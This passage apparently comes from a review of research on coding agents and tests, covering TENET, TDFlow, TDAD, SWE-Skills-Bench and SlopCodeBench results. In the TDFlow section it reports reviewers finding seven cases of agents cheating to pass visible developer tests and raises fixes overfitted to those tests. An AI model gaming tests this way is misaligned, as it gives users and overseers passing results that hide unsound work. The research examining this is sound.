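TENET, an agent built by Hu and colleagues, runs the project's tests while the target function is missing and collects those that fail. It groups them by the code that calls the function directly, on the theory that different callers use the function in different ways. It then selects up to three tests, from different groups where possible, and prefers those that reach the function through the fewest intermediate calls. The agent reads these tests, searches the repository for relevant code, and writes the function. If a test fails, it can attempt up to five repairs, with a debugger available.

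The number of tests made a large difference to DeepSeek-V3:

| Tests given to the agent | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions solved | 35.7% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 44.3% | 33.1% |

The agent did worse with all the tests than with a single well-chosen one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to long prompts full of repetitive tests. However, TENET always runs the same tests it shows the model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra tests did harm in the prompt or during repair. A system could show the model three tests and still run all 68 before accepting its code. The best number of tests also varied between projects. On more-itertools, a library of small standalone tools, the agent solved 76.7% of functions with all the tests and 70.9% with three.

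The choice of tests mattered as much as the number. With three tests picked at random, the agent solved 32.9% of functions. Picking the tests with the fewest intermediate calls raised this to 41.5%, and spreading them across different callers as well raised it to 49.2%. For short standalone functions, by contrast, strong and weak sets of tests had worked about equally well in a prompt. The description of a function in a repository may leave out behavior that its callers depend on, so a well-chosen test can add more information.

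Hu and colleagues also measured separately how much tests help before the agent writes code and when it repairs that code. The agent solved 29.9% of functions without tests, 36.9% when it had them only before writing, 42.7% when it had them only for repair, and 49.2% with both. The combined gain is almost the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that reading a test and running it help with different functions. But repair also raised the agent's input from about 33,000 tokens per function to 138,000, so some of the gain from repair may come from the extra computation.

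With Claude Sonnet 4, TENET solved 69.1% of the functions, compared with 59.6% for SWE-agent and 59.2% for OpenHands, two general-purpose coding agents. Those agents received three random tests, so TENET's better choice of tests may account for much of its lead. On a second benchmark, RepoEval, TENET led the next best agent by only 2.2 points.

### Tests from people and tests from the model

TENET needs a project that already has tests for the missing code, but when a user reports a new bug, someone has to write the test first. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) compared tests written by people with tests written by a model on SWE-bench Verified. The human tests were the developers' own, which the benchmark normally hides.

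TDFlow splits the work among several agents so that none of them has to handle a very long context:

1. One agent reads the code and the failing tests and proposes a fix. It can't edit files or run commands.
2. Software applies the fix to the original code and runs the new tests and the project's older ones.
3. For each test that fails, a separate agent investigates with a debugger and writes a report on the cause.
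4. The first agent receives the reports and all the earlier fixes, and proposes another fix to the original code.

The loop runs up to ten times. If no fix passes every test, TDFlow returns the fix that passes the most new tests without breaking any older ones. GPT-5 wrote the fixes and reports, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests when the system had to supply its own.

| Source of the new tests | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
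|---|---|---|
| Developers | 94.3% | $1.01 |
| Developers, without the debugging agents | 87.2% | $0.73 |
| Model | 68.0% | $4.12 |

TDFlow solved 93.3% of the tasks where all the model's tests were valid. A test counted as valid if it failed on the original code and passed after the developers' fix. Han and colleagues conclude that models can already fix repositories about as well as people, and that the main remaining obstacle is writing good tests.

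The results don't support a claim that strong. The developers' tests also determined the score, so the 94.3% measures how often the system could pass tests it had already seen. Some of the developers' tests also check for requirements missing from the bug report, which an ordinary user's tests might not do. Three programmers checked 800 runs that used the developers' tests on two versions of the benchmark and found only seven cases of cheating, but they weren't looking for honest fixes that fit the visible tests too closely. The 94.3% also excludes 45 of the 500 tasks, which the system couldn't run.

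The 93.3% has a different weakness. It comes from tasks where the model understood the bug well enough to write valid tests, and those bugs are probably easier to fix as well. To measure the benefit of better tests, researchers would have to give the system human-written tests and judge its fixes with other hidden tests.

Han and colleagues gave several systems the developers' tests for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, and had them all use GPT-4.1, an older model. SWE-agent solved 49.0% of the tasks and TDFlow 88.8%, so good tests weren't enough by themselves for this model, and the way a system organises the work can matter a great deal. TDFlow's main weakness is that, unlike Yu and colleagues' TDD-Agent, it can't correct a wrong test. It keeps trying to pass the test until it runs out of rounds.

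### Finding the tests that a change might break

A fix can pass the new tests and still break something else. To notice this before it submits the fix, an agent has to run the right older tests. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, present a tool that finds them. (The name stands for Test-Driven Agentic Development, and the tool is unrelated to the method of the same abbreviation for writing AI agents' instructions.)

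The tool reads a Python project without running it. It records which functions call each other, which files import each other, and which tests check which code. When a file changes, the tool scores each test by its connection to that file:

**score = 0.7 × w + 0.3 × c**

Here w depends on the kind of connection and c on how reliable such connections are. A test that checks the changed code directly has w = 0.95 and c = 1, for a score of 0.965. A test connected only through an import has w = 0.5 and c = 0.45, for a score of 0.485. The agent receives a plain text file that lists the relevant tests for each source file. After a change, it looks up the file it edited and runs the tests listed for that file. The tool can miss connections that are made only at run time.

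Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder-30B that runs on a home computer. The agent received an ordinary prompt, that prompt plus instructions to follow test-driven development, or that prompt plus both the instructions and the list of tests.

| | Ordinary prompt | Test-driven instructions | Instructions and test list |
|---|---|---|---|
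| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with any fix submitted | 86% | 75% | 74% |
| Older tests broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Fixes that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With the instructions alone, the agent solved no more tasks than without them, and it broke more tests. Alonso and colleagues give two explanations: the long instructions took up space in the model's limited context that it needed for code, and the agent attempted more ambitious changes without knowing which tests to check. Their other trials give little support to the first explanation, because the agent solved the same share of tasks with a 119-line prompt as with a 49-line one.

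The instructions might also fail to prevent breakage for a simpler reason. A new test for the reported bug checks the behavior that the agent is trying to change, not the other features that depend on the same code. The project already has tests for those features, but an instruction to write a test first doesn't help the agent find them.

The evidence that the instructions did harm is weak, though, because a few fixes account for most of the broken tests. In one Django task, the fix written with test-driven instructions broke all 352 of the older tests, while the ordinary prompt's fix broke 4. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with severe damage. On the other 95 tasks, the totals are 156 broken tests for the ordinary prompt, 112 for the instructions, and 143 for the instructions with the test list. The instructions were therefore associated with slightly less damage than the ordinary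 prompt on these tasks, and the list made little difference.

The benefit of the test list is uncertain for the same reason. With the list, the agent submitted no fix for four of the five tasks. Avoiding a disastrous fix is useful, but the list may not have been the cause. The share of fixes that broke at least one test was almost the same in all three conditions.

In a second trial, with Qwen3.5-35B on 25 tasks, the agent solved six tasks without the tool and eight with it, and broke no tests either way. With the tool, it submitted fixes for 17 tasks instead of 10, perhaps because the list also helped it navigate the code. The agent also did much better after Alonso and colleagues cut the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20. Both models were small, and the researchers note that a stronger model with a larger context window might not have trouble with long instructions.

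### Test-driven instructions and what agents do anyway

Programmers can also give an agent such instructions by installing a skill, a text file of procedures and examples that the agent loads into its context. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public skills for software work. For each skill, they chose a real project and wrote ten tasks that the skill should help with. Four combinations of agent and model did every task once with the skill and once without it.

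On average, the share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%, and 92 of the 98 skills had no significant effect. One of these was `tdd-workflow`, which covers test-driven development. The table shows how many points it and three other testing skills added or removed:

| Skill | Codex, GPT-5.4 mini | Codex, Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code, Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
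| `tdd-workflow` | +0.3 | −1.8 | +13.0 | −3.4 | +2.1 |
| `vitest-unit-testing` | +41.3 | +0.6 | +8.0 | −9.5 | +10.1 |
| `go-testify-patterns` | 0.0 | +2.2 | +9.3 | +8.1 | +4.9 |
| `junit5-testing` | +2.6 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +10.5 | +3.9 |

With the same model, Kimi K2.6, the test-driven skill raised the score by 13.0 points in Claude Code and lowered it by 1.8 in Codex. Each task ran only once per condition, so much of this variation could be noise. The average gains for the last two skills were statistically significant. But only six of the 98 skills tested had significant effects, four positive and two negative, and testing that many skills at the usual 5% threshold can produce up to about five false positives.

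The `vitest-unit-testing` skill produced its gain of 41.3 points by getting Codex with GPT-5.4 mini to run the project's tests. Vitest is a tool for testing JavaScript programs, and the project didn't have it installed at the start. Without the skill, Codex installed the testing tools in only four of the ten tasks and submitted its code in the other six without running the tests. With the skill, it installed the tools and ran the tests every time. The other three combinations already did this on nine or ten of the tasks without the skill, so it made little difference to them.

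So most of these agents try to run a project's tests by default, even when they have to set up the environment first. They also write their own tests without being told to. In tasks about reading a program's settings, agents without the relevant skill often wrote code that passed their own tests but failed the researchers' checks. An instruction to test is more useful for an agent that would otherwise skip testing than for one that already tests its work.

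A detailed skill can also mislead an agent. One task required four files in a folder named `ci/`, but a template in the skill specified a different location. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 used that location and failed 14 of the 16 checks, all of which it had passed without the skill.

In their survey, Liang and colleagues point out that an agent may not follow the test-first procedure in a skill, and that following it may not improve the result. The scores for `tdd-workflow` and for Alonso and colleagues' instructions don't distinguish an agent that ignored the instructions from one that followed them to no effect.

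Anthropic has been more positive about test-driven development. Hu and colleagues cite its 2025 guide to Claude Code, and a talk that year by the agent's creator, Boris Cherny, for the view that the method becomes especially powerful with coding agents. The weak results for instructions to write tests first don't contradict this if the user supplies the tests. In the TENET experiments, well-chosen tests raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 19 points because they contained requirements that the agent couldn't get from the description. An instruction to write tests first adds no requirements, since it only gives the agent a procedure.

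### Code that has to keep changing

Tests usually check what a program does, not how easy it is to change. Alonso and colleagues cite a review by METR in which the maintainers of three Python projects looked at 296 changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, often because the code quality was poor or the change broke something else.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an agent has to keep building on its own code. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for text. In later steps, it has to make the program handle two more languages, search by code structure, automatically fix what it finds, and finally support three further languages. Each step starts a new conversation, so the agent has only the new requirements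 and the code it wrote before. It never sees the benchmark's tests.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The table shows the share of steps that five of them passed, first on all tests including those from earlier steps, then on the new step's tests, and finally on only the new tests of explicitly required behavior.

| Model | All tests | New tests | Explicitly stated behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
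| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |

GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests on 55 of the 196 steps, but on 26 of those its program failed a test from an earlier step. The model had either broken an old feature or never implemented it correctly. The tests were hidden, so the agent had no failure message to act on. Some of the tests cover edge cases that the agent had to infer, which partly explains the gap between the last two columns.

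Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a known wasteful pattern. Erosion measures how far the program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every branch. Each function gets a weight of

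**complexity × √(lines of code)**

and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 16 with 100 lines, and four of complexity 4 with 25 lines each. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

That is close to the average of 68% for the agents' programs, compared with 34% for 473 repositories written mostly by people. Verbosity averaged 44% for the agents and 19% for the repositories. Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the repositories. In one problem, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches. The comparison with people is rough, because the repositories are mostly larger and older, and a single change to one of them is often much smaller than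 a step in the benchmark.

Instructions to write better code helped at the start but usually didn't stop the decline. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, the average erosion of GPT-5.5's programs fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps on which the model passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Asking for a written plan first improved quality less and lowered the pass rate to 8.2%. Only GPT-5.4, with the list of bad habits, ended with better code than it started with.

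In test-driven development, the remedy for this kind of decline is to refactor after each new test passes. SlopCodeBench doesn't show whether this works for agents, because neither prompt included refactoring as a separate step and the agents didn't have the earlier tests to rerun.
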